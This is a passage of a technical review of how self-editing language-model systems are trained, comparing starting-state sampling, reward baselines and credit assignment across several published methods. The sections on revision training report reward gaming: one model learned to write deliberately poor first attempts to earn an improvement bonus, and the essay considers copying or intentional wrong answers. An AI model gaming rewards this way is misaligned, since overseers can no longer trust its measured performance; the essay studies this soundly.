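An editor's training could use a similar mixture. Suppose 20% of draws went to the seed, 40% to the node the search would choose next, and 40% to nodes in proportion to LSE's gap. In the example, node 3 would get 40% instead of none, and node 2 would get 18%. Training could start with more weight on the gap and shift towards the search's choices as the editor improved. Chen and colleagues call their rule a curriculum, which might suggest such a shift, but they don't describe one.

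### Scores that mislead

Any rule that looks for extreme scores will also select for luck. Suppose all 21 contexts in a tree had a true accuracy of 60%. If each score came from 400 answers, with a typical error of 2.4 points, the highest score would be about 4.5 points too high and the lowest about 4.5 points too low. LSE's rule would then find a gap of 9 points between equally accurate contexts. With 50 answers per score, the gap would be about 26 points.

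Pulling each node's score towards the tree's average gives a better estimate of the node's true accuracy. If the true accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points, then on average about 81% of a node's apparent distance from the tree's average would be real with 400 answers per score, but only about a third with 50.

Unlucky scores also affect the reward. LSE subtracts the context's pre-edit score, which Chen and colleagues describe as already known, so they presumably use the stored value. In the example with 21 equal contexts, an editor that returned the lowest-scoring one unchanged would receive a reward of about 4.5 points on average. This error makes individual updates noisier and makes the editor seem better than it is, but it doesn't bias the average update, because it is the same for every edit of that context. Scoring the starting context again would remove the false gain, but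 with four edits per context, it would require 25% more scoring.

Noisy scores would cause a different problem for TTT-Discover's rule. $Q(s)$ is the best result so far among the children of $s$ and can't fall while $s$ remains in the pool, so one child with a luckily high score would keep its parent's priority high for a long time. A parent with many children also has more chances of a lucky score. Using the average of the children's results would reduce this effect, and it would suit an editor better because an editor's average edit matters.

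Priorities based on variance are unreliable when they are estimated from few attempts. If a starting point has a true success rate of 10%, eight attempts will all fail 43% of the time. Its priority is then zero, although the model could learn from it. Fatemi smooths the success rate over successive visits. Problems that the model always solves go into one pool, and problems that it never solves go into another. Every ten steps, the system retests one problem from the solved pool and three from the unsolved pool. Otherwise it might never retry a problem that was once too hard, even after the model had improved enough to solve it.

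Under LSE's rule, the best node in each tree has a gap of zero throughout training. A strictly proportional rule would therefore never select that node, even if the editor later became good enough to improve it.

### Too few distinct states

Strong priorities can reduce a large pool to a few states that training uses again and again. One measure of variety is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_n p(n)^2},$$

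which gives the number of equally likely nodes that would be as varied. In the five-node example it is 5 for uniform sampling, 4.8 for Evo² and 2.9 for LSE's proportional rule. ExIt's rule gives 3.9 at $\kappa = 200$. At $\kappa = 1{,}000$, node 3 would receive 97% of the draws and the measure would fall to 1.1.

Jiang and colleagues saw a loss of variety in a version of ExIt that used only the priorities, without asking the model to improve its earlier responses. In a task that involves calling software tools, this version trained on far fewer distinct user requests than ordinary training did. On held-out mathematics problems, it scored 18.8%, compared with 18.7% for ordinary training, so choosing problems by variance brought almost no benefit. Adding steps in which the model revised its own work restored much of the variety. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the lost variety may explain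 why priorities alone did less well than the full method.

Repetition could be especially harmful for an editor, because it could learn what to write for one particular database, which would be of little use on a new one. LSE's training makes about 16,000 draws from 4,000 nodes. Under the proportional rule, a node whose gap is five times the average would be drawn about 20 times, and the editor would write 80 new versions of the same context.

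The usual protection is to make some draws without using the priorities. In Fatemi's experiment, 12.5% of batches were sampled uniformly from the problems still in the main queue. A similar share in LSE would guarantee some practice on every node, including the best one in each tree. TTT-Discover bans relatives from the same batch, which spreads the draws across branches, but the search can still return to the same branch at the next step.

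### Keeping the seed in training

Keeping the seed in the pool protects the editor's skill at the first edit only if training continues to draw it, and some of the rules neglect it as training goes on. In TTT-Discover, $n(s)$ includes the expansions of all descendants. If the whole pool descends from one seed, $n(s)$ for that seed equals $T$, and its exploration bonus is

$$c\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\frac{P(s)}{\sqrt{1+T}}.$$

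The last factor shrinks with every expansion anywhere in the pool, and the seed's rank usually falls too, so the search will seldom return to the seed even though it stays in the pool. This does no harm when searching for a single record, but an editor trained the same way could become good at late revisions and worse at the first one.

ExIt's priorities can cause the same neglect more gradually. Once the model handles the first step reliably, its results there vary less, so that step's priority drops. ExIt guards against this by regularly drawing from the original tasks.

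LSE's rule usually does the opposite. The seed's gap equals the search's total gain in that tree, so a successful search gives the seed a high priority. In the example, the seed gets 34% of the draws, far more than its 4% share of a 25-round chain. But if no edit in a tree beat the seed, the seed's gap is zero, and the editor gets no practice at making a first edit where the earlier editor failed.

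The reserved share in Evo² avoids both extremes because it doesn't depend on scores. Too large a share reduces coverage only slightly, as the earlier calculation with a fifth of all draws showed, but it wastes computation once the first edit has become routine. A system could start with a small share and regularly test the editor on the seed, as Fatemi does with solved problems. It would raise the share only if the results got worse.

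## Training one edit at a time from a sampled state

In *Learning to Self-Evolve*, each training batch contains 32 stored contexts, which serve as starting states, along with their performance records. The editing policy writes four new versions of each context, and the action model answers the holdout problems using each of the 128 new versions. Training then adjusts the editing policy's weights to make high-reward edits more likely and low-reward edits less likely. The updated policy writes the edits for the next batch.

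The reward applies to the rewrite as a whole. If $w_1, \dots, w_K$ are the tokens the editor writes, then

$$\log f_\psi(c' \mid s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log f_\psi(w_k \mid s, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}),$$

and the update multiplies the gradient of every term by the same number. Suppose a rewrite adds nine helpful rules and a harmful one, and the score rises by 4 points. Training then makes all ten rules more likely. The harmful rule loses ground only if edits without it tend to score higher.

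### Why the reward subtracts the old score

The obvious reward is the holdout score after the edit. Chen and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong with it. One edit takes a context from 80% down to 70%, and another takes a different context from 30% up to 60%. By the score afterwards, the harmful edit earns 0.7 and the helpful one only 0.6. LSE therefore rewards the improvement,

$$r = \bar R(c') - \bar R(c),$$

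which gives −0.1 and +0.3.

The example makes the post-edit score look worse than it is, because the two edits start from different contexts and the reward is meant to shift probability among edits of the same context. For a given state, subtracting a baseline, which is any number that doesn't depend on the edit, leaves the expected gradient unchanged. As the previous section noted, a reward that is the same for every edit cancels out on average, because the probabilities of all possible edits add up to 1 whatever the weights are. The score before the edit is a valid baseline because the edit can't change it. It is also the score the editor would get by returning the context unchanged.

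Both rewards therefore push the editor in the same direction on average, but individual updates differ a great deal. Suppose the context at 80% has only two possible edits, each with probability one half. Edit A lowers the score to 70%, and edit B leaves it at 80%. The table shows how far one sampled edit moves the log odds of choosing B, before multiplication by the learning rate.

| Reward | Editor draws A | Editor draws B | Average |
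|---|---|---|---|
| Score after the edit | −0.35 | +0.40 | +0.025 |
| Improvement | +0.05 | 0 | +0.025 |

With the post-edit score, every draw of A makes A more likely. Each draw of B raises B's probability slightly more, so the editor comes to favor B only after many draws. With the improvement reward, no draw makes A more likely.

A good baseline matters more when the starting states vary in quality. If training always began with the same context on the same database, subtracting a constant, such as the average score so far, would remove most of the noise. When contexts are sampled from a pool, a constant is too low for strong contexts and too high for weak ones. Suppose starting scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and gains average 2 points with a standard deviation of 5, whatever the starting score. After subtracting the overall average, the mean squared reward is $10^2 + 5^2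 = 125$. With the improvement reward, which subtracts each context's own starting score, it is $5^2 + 2^2 = 29$. If all the starting scores were equal, subtracting the overall average would give a slightly lower value, 25.

### What the reward ablation compares

Chen and colleagues also trained an editor with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method that samples several outputs for the same input and compares each with the group's average. The untrained editor scored 62.2% on BIRD. GRPO training raised the score to 63.0%, while training with LSE's improvement reward raised it to 67.3%.

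GRPO works the same whether the reward is the post-edit score or the improvement, because all edits in a group share the same pre-edit score and subtracting the group's average cancels it. The experiment therefore compares two ways of setting the baseline. GRPO estimates it from the group, which here contained only four edits, while LSE uses the pre-edit score, which is already known.

Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a context at 66% has four edits that score 66, 67, 65 and 66, while a context at 45% has edits that score 50, 60, 40 and 50. A one-point difference is well within the chance error of a holdout score, yet GRPO gives both groups the same values of 0, +1.4, −1.4 and 0. The improvement rewards, in points, are 0, +1, −1 and 0 for the strong context and +5, +15, −5 and +5 for the weak one, so the large differences count for more than the noise.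 This could explain part of the result, though Chen and colleagues don't say whether their version of GRPO included the division.

The 4.3-point gap is larger than chance error in the holdout scores would normally produce. But training runs also differ by chance, and Chen and colleagues report a single result for each method, on BIRD only. They kept all other settings the same, so GRPO might have done better with its own tuning.

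The improvement reward needs no group for comparison, so it also works with a single edit per context. LSE doesn't take advantage of this. The same 128 edits could start from 128 contexts instead of 32, which would give the editor more variety in each batch.

### When the best next edit is the wrong one

Over a chain of edits, the improvement rewards add up to the final score minus the first, because the intermediate scores cancel. A run that goes from 50% to 55%, 53% and then 60% earns +5, −2 and +7, or 10 points in all. An editor that maximised the whole sum would also maximise the final score.

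LSE maximises each term separately, which is not the same as maximising their sum, because each edit also determines the context that the next one starts from. Suppose a context scores 60% and has grown into a long list of overlapping rules. The editor can add another rule or reorganise the list by topic. Reorganising loses a useful example and lowers the score by 1 point, but it exposes a contradiction between two rules, and fixing that raises the score by 6 points in the next round.

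| First edit | After round 1 | After round 2 | Reward for the first edit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a rule | 61% | 62% | +1 | +2 |
| Reorganise | 59% | 65% | −1 | +5 |

LSE's update favours adding a rule, although reorganising leads to a final score 3 points higher.

Sampling intermediate states doesn't solve this problem. If the pool contains the reorganised list, training can start from it, and the editor can learn to make the 6-point correction. But the correction gets all the credit, so the editor doesn't learn to reorganise lists. A pool that grows during training could worsen this, because an editor that stops reorganising also stops adding reorganised lists to the pool. Tree search can return to a context that scores 59% only if the editor has written it.

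A more direct remedy is to let the editor continue for several rounds after the edit and use the final score as the reward, much as No-Regret Policy Iteration does. In a linear chain, the extra rounds add little computation because only the last context needs a holdout score. With LSE's evaluation settings, each extra round requires ten answers for the performance record, while a holdout score requires 400. The larger problems are that training has to wait for the extra rounds and that later edits add noise to the first edit's reward.

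### Training on whole sequences

An editor could also train on complete runs, with each edit receiving credit for the gains that follow it. The current editor produces every state in such a run, so training would not rely on a pool of stale states. Chen and colleagues accept that this might yield a stronger editor. They chose single edits because a run takes many rounds in sequence and it is hard to tell which edits deserve credit for the outcome.

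Training on whole runs would take almost the same amount of computing per edit, because scoring takes up nearly all of it either way. But separate edits can run in parallel, while the rounds of a run have to happen in order, so each update would have to wait for 25 rounds instead of one.

Assigning credit to individual edits is a bigger problem. Suppose gains vary independently from edit to edit with a standard deviation of 5 points. If every edit in a 25-round run is rewarded with the run's total gain, the reward has a standard deviation of 25 points. Detecting that one kind of edit is slightly better than another then takes about 25 times as many examples as it would if each edit were rewarded with its own gain. Leaving out the gains from earlier edits reduces this factor to 13 on average.

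Complete runs may also rarely reach the most useful states. Wang and colleagues give a version of this argument for ThetaEvolve, their system for mathematical problems. If a good program is ten improvements away and the model has a 10% chance of finding each, a run with one attempt at each will find all ten about once in ten billion tries. If the intermediate programs are stored, the model can start from any of them with a 10% chance of finding the next improvement, so it has successes to learn from.

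Training over several rounds works for some tasks. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and Pan (2025) trained a model to write and revise programs for graphics processors. The share of correct programs rose from 56% to 82%, and the model gained more from extra rounds than from extra independent attempts.

*Learning to Evolve*, a method tested on the design of molecules, gives each turn credit for its improvement over the initial solution and adds credit for the improvements accumulated over the whole run. In the invented example, if the method simply adds up the improvements, adding a rule would accumulate 1 + 2 = 3 points and reorganising would accumulate −1 + 5 = 4. The credit for the whole run would then favour reorganising, while the credit for the first turn would still favour adding a rule. Which edit gets more credit overall depends on how the method weights the two.

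### Two ways to practise a revision

*MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared training on separate revisions with training on whole sequences, though its sequences had only two turns. The model is given a picture of a chart and writes Python code to redraw it. It then receives the chart its code produced, or an error message, and revises the code.

In full-trajectory training, the model makes eight independent pairs of attempts at each chart, and the reward for a pair affects both attempts. With a shared first turn, the model makes one attempt and writes eight revisions of it, and training rewards only the revisions. This is close to LSE's method, except that the starting state always comes from the current model. As the model's first attempts get better during training, they become harder to improve.

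The table shows results on ChartMimic, a benchmark that scores from 0 to 100 how closely the new chart matches the original in type, layout, text and colour.

| Training | First attempt | Revision | Charts improved | Code repeated unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Full trajectory, bonus for improving | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| Shared first turn | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 16.8% |
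| Shared first turn, then full trajectory | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 21.6% |

With full-trajectory training alone, the model repeated its code in almost half the cases. Tang and colleagues explain that before reinforcement learning, its revisions made working code slightly worse on average, so repeating the code was safer. Sharing a first turn across the eight revisions makes training depend more on the quality of the revisions, because none can gain an advantage from a better first attempt. Adding full-trajectory training afterwards gave the highest scores and preserved most of the ability to revise, though this version also had an extra stage of training.

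The bonus for improvement backfired because the model learned to write very poor first attempts that were easy to improve. Only 64.5% of its first programs ran, compared with 91.8% without the bonus.

LSE's editor can't use this trick, because its starting context comes from the pool. Even over a whole run, rewards equal to the change in score wouldn't encourage it, since the penalty for damaging a context would equal the reward for repairing it. Tang and colleagues instead gave a fixed bonus for any improvement, with no penalty for a bad start.

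Tang and colleagues trained the model on a single revision but tested it on up to four. Among charts that the code had already drawn, the average gain was 0.30 points for the first revision, then 0.12, 0.10 and −0.12 for the next three. The later charts had less left to improve, and the model had never trained on revising a revision. The experiment can't show how much each of these contributed to the decline.

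### Practising on another model's mistakes

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues found that it matters a great deal whose mistakes a model learns to correct. They had models attempt a problem, look for a possible error and answer again, without telling them whether the first answer was right. In one method, they paired wrong answers from the original model with correct ones and trained the model to imitate the corrections. On mathematics problems, the model became better at correcting the original model's answers but worse at correcting its own.

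A similar split appeared in programming. The table compares the imitation method with SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues' reinforcement-learning method, which trains the model on its own current answers. One test used a fixed set of faulty programs from another model, PaLM 2. In the other, each model wrote programs and then revised them.

| Model | Repairs of PaLM 2's programs | Own first attempts | After own revisions |
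|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.3% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Imitation | 59.8% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 52.4% | 64.6% |

The two trained models look almost equally good on the fixed set, but when they revise their own programs, one gains 12 points and the other loses 2. Testing an editor only on stored contexts could miss a difference like this.

The result is only limited evidence against LSE's pool, because the imitation method took both the mistakes and the corrections from the original model's answers, whereas LSE takes only the starting states from storage and has the current editor write every edit. In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues also had SCoRe correct first attempts from the original model. They report that this helped substantially, especially with limited data, but give no figures.

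Imitation can work better when the training contexts reflect earlier edits. In *Editing as Language*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train agents to edit their own working context during long programming tasks by deleting, rewriting or adding blocks of text. Recorded runs contain no such edits, so a stronger teacher model supplies them. The researchers carry out each edit before asking for the next, so the teacher works from the current context. By the fifth editing decision, earlier edits had removed a median of 37% of the original record. In a test on 40 runs, no run labelled this way contained an edit to a block that was already gone, compared with 95% of runs when all the edits were marked on the original record.

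This method is called distillation with evolving contexts. The contexts evolve under the teacher's edits, so the trained agent may still reach unfamiliar contexts when it edits differently. Before any editing begins, the teacher reads the complete run and marks when each block stops being useful. This helps prevent deletions that look harmless at first but cause problems later.

Average success rates rose by 5.6 points for one model and 4.5 for another. Deng and colleagues didn't train an agent on edits marked on the original record, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the evolving contexts. They also left reinforcement learning for later work.

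*Teaching LLMs to Self-Evolve* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning on synthesised states from the middle of a search. Each state contains a program, its score and a history of earlier attempts. The trained model beat the strongest alternative by 10 points on coding tasks like those in training and by 24 points on unfamiliar ones. LSE's editor receives no history. A history could show that the last edit had reorganised the rules and that the work was unfinished.

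### When the safest edit is no edit

A policy that starts from a good inherited state can often do well by returning it unchanged, even when the starting states are fresh. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train the second answer, both answers became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow. The model had learned to get the first answer right and then leave it unchanged, which worked as well on the training problems as learning to correct mistakes.

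SCoRe counters this in two stages. It first trains the second answer while keeping the first close to the original model's, so that there are still mistakes to correct. It then trains both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second,

$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is ideally above 1. On mathematics problems, the second answer was 4.4 points more accurate than the first, compared with 2.6 without the bonus and 2.2 without the first stage.

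This bonus could teach the model to get the first answer wrong on purpose, the same trick that Tang and colleagues saw, because a wrong answer followed by a right one earns $1 + \alpha$ in total, while two right answers earn only 2. But accuracy on the first answer was 60.0% both with and without the bonus, so the model didn't learn to do this.

ThetaEvolve penalizes repetition directly. Wang and colleagues normally reward a new program by its own score, so copying a strong stored program would earn more than most real attempts to improve it. To prevent this, they give an unchanged program −0.3. A program that produces no solution gets −0.2, and one with an invalid solution gets −0.1, so failed attempts are penalized less than leaving the program unchanged. The penalty for matching any other stored program, mentioned earlier, keeps the model from copying a different strong program instead.

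LSE's improvement reward is zero for an unchanged context, which can be the best average reward if most edits do harm. Suppose an edit has a one-in-four chance of gaining 6 points and otherwise loses 4. Its average reward is −1.5, so LSE's training would favour leaving the context alone. That is sensible in a linear chain, but a tree search can discard the failures, and in four independent tries it has a 68% chance of finding the 6-point gain. A copy wastes a round of the search, so a penalty for copying makes more sense there.

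Such a penalty would be easy to evade when the state is a page of instructions, because changing one word makes the text new. Penalising every edit that brings no clear gain would be stricter, but it would also punish an editor for leaving a context alone when no edit can improve it. Deng and colleagues keep parts of their training data where the teacher declined to edit, so that the agent learns when to do nothing. But such examples can have too strong an effect. When Kumar and colleagues added pairs of correct answers to the data for their imitation method, to discourage needless changes, the model's second answers were correct on exactly the same problems as its first.

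## What the experiments show about starting states

A direct test of starting states would train two editors identically, except that one would always start from the seed context and the other from a pool of earlier edits. After training, both editors would have their weights fixed and use the same search to edit from the seed for many rounds. Any consistent difference between them would come from the contexts they trained on. Hardly any published experiments do this. Most change something else along with the starting states, or compare a trained editor only with an untrained one.

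### Always starting from the first program

ThetaEvolve trains a model while it searches for better answers to mathematical problems. Wang and colleagues tested a setup much like seed-only training, in which the model started every attempt from the initial program. This model did much worse than one trained on programs from the growing database. It even did worse than an untrained model that searched with the database, so access to earlier programs helped more than training did.

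Mismatched training can't be the whole explanation, though. In ThetaEvolve, the training run is also the search, and it is scored by the best program it finds. Drawing starting programs from the database therefore changes what the model trains on and also lets each attempt build on a long line of earlier ones. On the circle problem, the initial program reaches a total radius of 0.96, while the best known packings reach about 2.636. A model that always starts from the initial program has to make that whole improvement in one rewrite, and it would probably fail even with ideal training.

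The table shows how much training improves results when every attempt can use the database. The goal in the autocorrelation problems is to find a function that gives the tightest possible bound in an inequality. In the Hadamard problem, it is to find a 29-by-29 matrix of 1s and −1s with the largest possible determinant. Each figure is an average over three runs, and the untrained searches ran for one and a half to three times as many steps as the trained ones.

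| Problem | 1.5B model, untrained | 1.5B model, trained | 8B model, untrained | 8B model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.099 | 2.350 | 2.63595 | 2.63598 |
| Second autocorrelation (higher is better) | – | – | 0.942 | 0.944 |
| Third autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.677 | 1.641 | 1.549 | 1.521 |
| Hadamard matrix (higher is better) | 0.492 | 0.481 | 0.552 | 0.570 |

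Training gave better results in six of the seven comparisons, and in all seven when both searches had the same number of steps. The results of individual trained and untrained runs overlap considerably. On the third autocorrelation problem, one untrained run of the smaller model reached 1.616 after 200 steps, which is better than the 1.694 reached by the trained run with the same random seed. With the larger model, both trained and untrained runs beat the circle packing that AlphaEvolve had found, so that result is due more to the search than to the training.

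### Separating reuse from training

Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how much of the benefit comes from reach. They applied TTT-Discover to a competition for writing fast kernels, small programs that run calculations on a graphics processor. The task was a matrix operation from AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Every setting used the same open model, gpt-oss-120b, and 25,600 attempts. They varied whether attempts started from stored kernels, whether the model trained, and what the training rewarded.

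| Best runtime in microseconds | No training | Training for the average result | Training for the best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always start from the original kernel | 5,352 | 5,329 | 5,274 |
| Start from stored kernels | 2,061 | 1,986 | 1,203 |

Without stored kernels, training made almost no difference. Stored kernels made the result 2.6 times as fast without training, and since the weights never changed, that gain came entirely from how far the same model could get from better starting points. Training for the best results then made it another 1.7 times as fast. The trained run with stored kernels reached 1,203 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry and 5,274 for the trained run without stored kernels. The 4.4-fold difference between the two trained runs includes the 2.6-fold gain that required no training, so attributing all of it to better training states would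 greatly overstate their contribution.

Even the factor of 1.7 isn't clear evidence for matched training, because a model trained only from the original kernel might also have done well if the researchers had then let it work from stored kernels. They didn't try this because they needed only the kernel, not the model. Their argument for reusing solutions is that it lets an attempt get further. They also write that a fixed starting point makes sense in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a policy has to perform well from the states it will meet in use. A self-editing model in use mostly works from states other than the fixed starting point.

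The kernel results also depend heavily on what the training rewards. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, $\mathbb{E}[R]$. TTT-Discover instead maximises

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[e^{\beta(s) R(s,a)}\big],$$

which gives most of the weight to the best attempts $a$ from a starting point $s$. Take three attempts with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Ordinary training discourages the worst, encourages the best, and leaves the middle one alone, with weights of −1, 0 and +1. With $\beta = 1$, the new objective gives weights of about −0.73, −0.27 and +1, so it discourages the middling attempt as well. TTT-Discover adjusts $\beta$ for each starting point, and a constant value gave a runtime of 1,484 microseconds.

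Training on stored kernels with the ordinary objective improved the runtime by less than 4%. In LSE, an editor trained with GRPO on the same pool of contexts beat the untrained editor by only 0.8 points. In both systems, good starting states helped little until the researchers also found a suitable training signal.

Having stored kernels to start from mattered much more than the rule for choosing among them. A simple rule that usually takes the best kernel so far, but chooses at random 10% of the time, reached 1,329 microseconds, compared with 1,203 for TTT-Discover's own rule. The researchers report only one best kernel per setting, so luck could account for this gap. They also say that more tuning might improve the weaker settings. Neither luck nor tuning would explain the much larger gap between 1,203 microseconds and the 5,274 reached without stored kernels.

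Reach matters less where a single attempt can do more. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which concerns how evenly one can split a set of whole numbers, each attempt writes a program that can run its own search for up to ten minutes. The untrained model's 25,600 independent attempts gave an upper bound of 0.380906, better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380924, and TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876. In the kernel competition, independent attempts produced a much slower kernel than TTT-Discover did, with official timings of 5,390 and 1,161 microseconds.

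Most of TTT-Discover's other results were also strong. It improved the bound for the first autocorrelation inequality but not the second, and its programs would have won two past programming contests. In a second kernel competition, it did no better than the leading human entry. These results are for the whole system, which combines stored solutions, training and the special objective.

### What remained in the weights

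To test what the trained model could do without the database from its training run, Wang and colleagues took the smaller model after 150 steps of their best circle-packing run and used it, with fixed weights, in a new search that started with an empty database. It improved faster than the original model had and ended with a better packing, though a slightly worse one than the full training run had found. The trained and original models used the same kind of database, so the difference between their results came from the weights.

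The model trained on circle packing also did better than the original model on the third autocorrelation and Hadamard problems, which it had never trained on. This suggests it hadn't just memorised good circle-packing programs. Its average on those problems often matched or beat that of models trained on them. Learning the output format doesn't explain the gain either, because a model rewarded only for making a valid change to the program averaged 1.678 on the third autocorrelation problem, no better than the untrained model's 1.677.

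This is good evidence that training on a pool teaches a model something general about improving programs. It would be stronger if the checkpoint didn't come from the best of three runs. More importantly, the comparison is with an untrained model, so it leaves open whether training that always started from the initial program would have taught the same thing. Wang and colleagues could have tested this simply by loading the model trained that way into the same database search.

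Such a comparison exists for harness editors. As described earlier, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained one editor with later-round harnesses and one without, and the two performed nearly equally well by the end. Both used the same search, so neither had an advantage in reach, which brings this experiment closer to the ideal design than those on ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover. Picking the best of eight candidates in each round may still have hidden a difference in the quality of typical edits.

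### Adding revisions to ordinary training

Jiang and colleagues started with ordinary training and added the components described earlier one at a time until they had the full ExIt method, so we can see what happens when a model starts to train on its own earlier responses. They used three models of three to seven billion weights, one for each kind of task. Ordinary training always begins from the original tasks, so it serves as seed-only training here.

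The table gives the average score after revision and its standard deviation over three training runs. The figure in brackets is the gain from the first response to the last. The last response comes after 16 revisions in mathematics and machine learning, and after four in tool use.

| Training | Mathematics | Tool use | Machine-learning competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 ± 0.7 (−0.4) | 60.5 ± 0.4 (+0.1) | 4.2 ± 1.0 (+2.4) |
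| Ordinary | 18.7 ± 0.4 (+1.1) | 73.5 ± 1.5 (−0.5) | 48.0 ± 0.7 (+9.1) |
| Plus choice by variance | 18.8 ± 0.7 (+0.9) | 75.4 ± 1.2 (+1.0) | 53.0 ± 9.7 (+11.9) |
| Plus improving earlier responses | 19.6 ± 0.7 (+1.2) | 75.5 ± 1.2 (+3.4) | 47.8 ± 2.5 (+9.4) |
| Plus different approaches | 20.1 ± 0.7 (+1.6) | 76.8 ± 2.2 (+0.6) | 57.3 ± 7.3 (+10.1) |
| Full method | 20.4 ± 0.5 (+2.0) | 76.4 ± 1.0 (+1.2) | 58.6 ± 2.5 (+8.4) |

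Training on earlier responses raised the mathematics score by 0.8 points compared with choosing starting states by variance alone. It did not change the tool-use score, and it lowered the average on machine-learning competitions by 5.2 points. With three runs each, none of these results is strong evidence of a difference. The gain in mathematics is only about 1.4 times its standard error, and the drop in machine learning is smaller than its standard error because the runs without earlier responses varied so much.

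The full method's lead over ordinary training is much clearer, at 1.7, 2.9 and 10.6 points, but several other things had also changed by then. All the versions shared the same learning rate, buffer size and chance of revising an earlier response only in mathematics. In tool use, for example, the version that revises earlier responses had half the learning rate of ordinary training. Its buffer was twice as large as the previous version's, and it drew from the buffer half the time instead of a fifth of the time.

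In machine learning, the full method's entire lead over ordinary training was there before the first revision. If training on later states mainly taught a model to handle later states, most of that lead should have appeared during revision. Subtracting the gains in brackets from the final scores puts the first response at about 39 after ordinary training and 50 after the full method. The 16 revisions then added 9.1 points for ordinary training and 8.4 for the full method. In mathematics, about half of the full method's lead was there before the first revision.

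The tool-use results fit the expected pattern better. With practice on earlier responses, the gain from revision rose from 1.0 to 3.4 points, but the first response got about 2 points worse, and the two changes cancelled out in the total. One would expect this trade-off when training draws less often from the original tasks, but the different settings might also have caused it. Jiang and colleagues give no standard deviation for the gains.

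Greater variety in training may explain why the full method improved even first responses. The researchers found that a model couldn't learn one of the three machine-learning tasks, predicting which requests for free pizza would succeed, when it trained on that task alone, but could when it also trained on the other two. Programs drawn from a buffer may help in the same way, by giving the model more kinds of problem to learn from. If so, a buffer could be useful even for an editor that makes a single edit, but the benefit would have little to do with matching the states the editor meets in use.

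The ExIt models also kept improving beyond the number of revisions they had trained on. The mathematics model trained on an average of fewer than two revisions, but at the sixteenth revision it was still correcting more answers than it spoiled on most test sets. Ordinary training also produced a gain over 16 revisions, about half as large. Skill at early revisions evidently carried over to later ones.

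Handling more rounds of revision than the training pool contains may be harder for a model that edits instructions, because its input can grow from one sentence into a page of rules. In ExIt's mathematics experiments, the model is given the problem and its latest answer at every revision, so its input at the tenth revision looks much like its input at the first. ExIt's results suggest that a pool needn't contain every depth that will occur in use, but they don't show that two or three rounds of editing would be enough for LSE.

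### Trained editors against untrained ones

Chen and colleagues compared their trained editor with several untrained ones, including GPT-5, using the same action model and tree search for all. These are the percentage scores on the five BIRD databases.

| Database | Seed context | Untrained Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 | LSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 51.0 | 63.7 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Toxicology | 60.3 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.5 |
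| Codebase | 63.7 | 70.2 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Formula 1 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 54.3 | 59.8 |
| Card Games | 56.5 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 64.0 |
| Average | 57.2 | 62.2 | 65.2 | 67.3 |

The trained editor did better than its untrained version on all five databases, and two thirds of the total gain came from Financial and Toxicology. It led GPT-5 on four and tied on Codebase, but more than half of that lead came from Formula 1, where GPT-5 did badly. Chen and colleagues publish no error bars. A paired t-test on the five differences gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the lead over the untrained editor and 0.11 for the lead over GPT-5. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two editors were equally good on average. The test can't account for luck in training because each method has only one result.

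On MMLU-Redux, the trained editor improved on the untrained one in eight of the ten subjects. Its average of 73.3% was only slightly above GPT-5's 72.5%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Chen and colleagues describe the two models as matched on this benchmark.

LSE's training very probably works, but we can't tell how much of its success comes from starting in the edit tree, because the experiment compares the complete training method with no training. An editor trained only on the seed might have scored 63% or 67%, and these results don't favour either guess.

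The same gap appears in Evo², which keeps harnesses of several depths in its pool. Xu and colleagues replaced the untrained editor with the trained one, keeping the search procedure, the model doing the tasks and the parent harnesses fixed. The score rose from 61.8% to 78.0% on Polyglot (p = 0.001) and from 46% to 51% on SWE-bench Verified, which asks for fixes to real software (p = 0.086). On two benchmarks that test memory of long conversations, scores rose by 9.3 points on LoCoMo, where the harness had evolved, and by 10.6 on LongMemEval, where it hadn't.

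Both editors had the same search and parents, so reach doesn't confound this comparison. The trained editor also had supervised training on successful edits, reinforcement learning, and practice reviewing its own changes. Xu and colleagues didn't train a version that always started from the original harness, so we don't know how many of the 16 points on Polyglot came from the pool.

The full Evo² system scored 82.1% on Polyglot, compared with 62.6% for the best of four earlier systems. Its lead was 7.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and only 2 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The earlier systems all used the untrained model as editor, whereas Evo² trains its editor and also combines ideas from different branches of its tree. On these benchmarks, at least, the final scores come from tasks the search hadn't used.

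### The best of 25 rounds

LSE's search uses 50 holdout problems to choose which contexts to edit, and Chen and colleagues then take each run's best score on the same problems. Both the search and the final choice therefore favour contexts that happen to do well on these problems, a weakness that Evo²'s main results avoid. The editor itself never sees the problems, because its performance records come from other questions.

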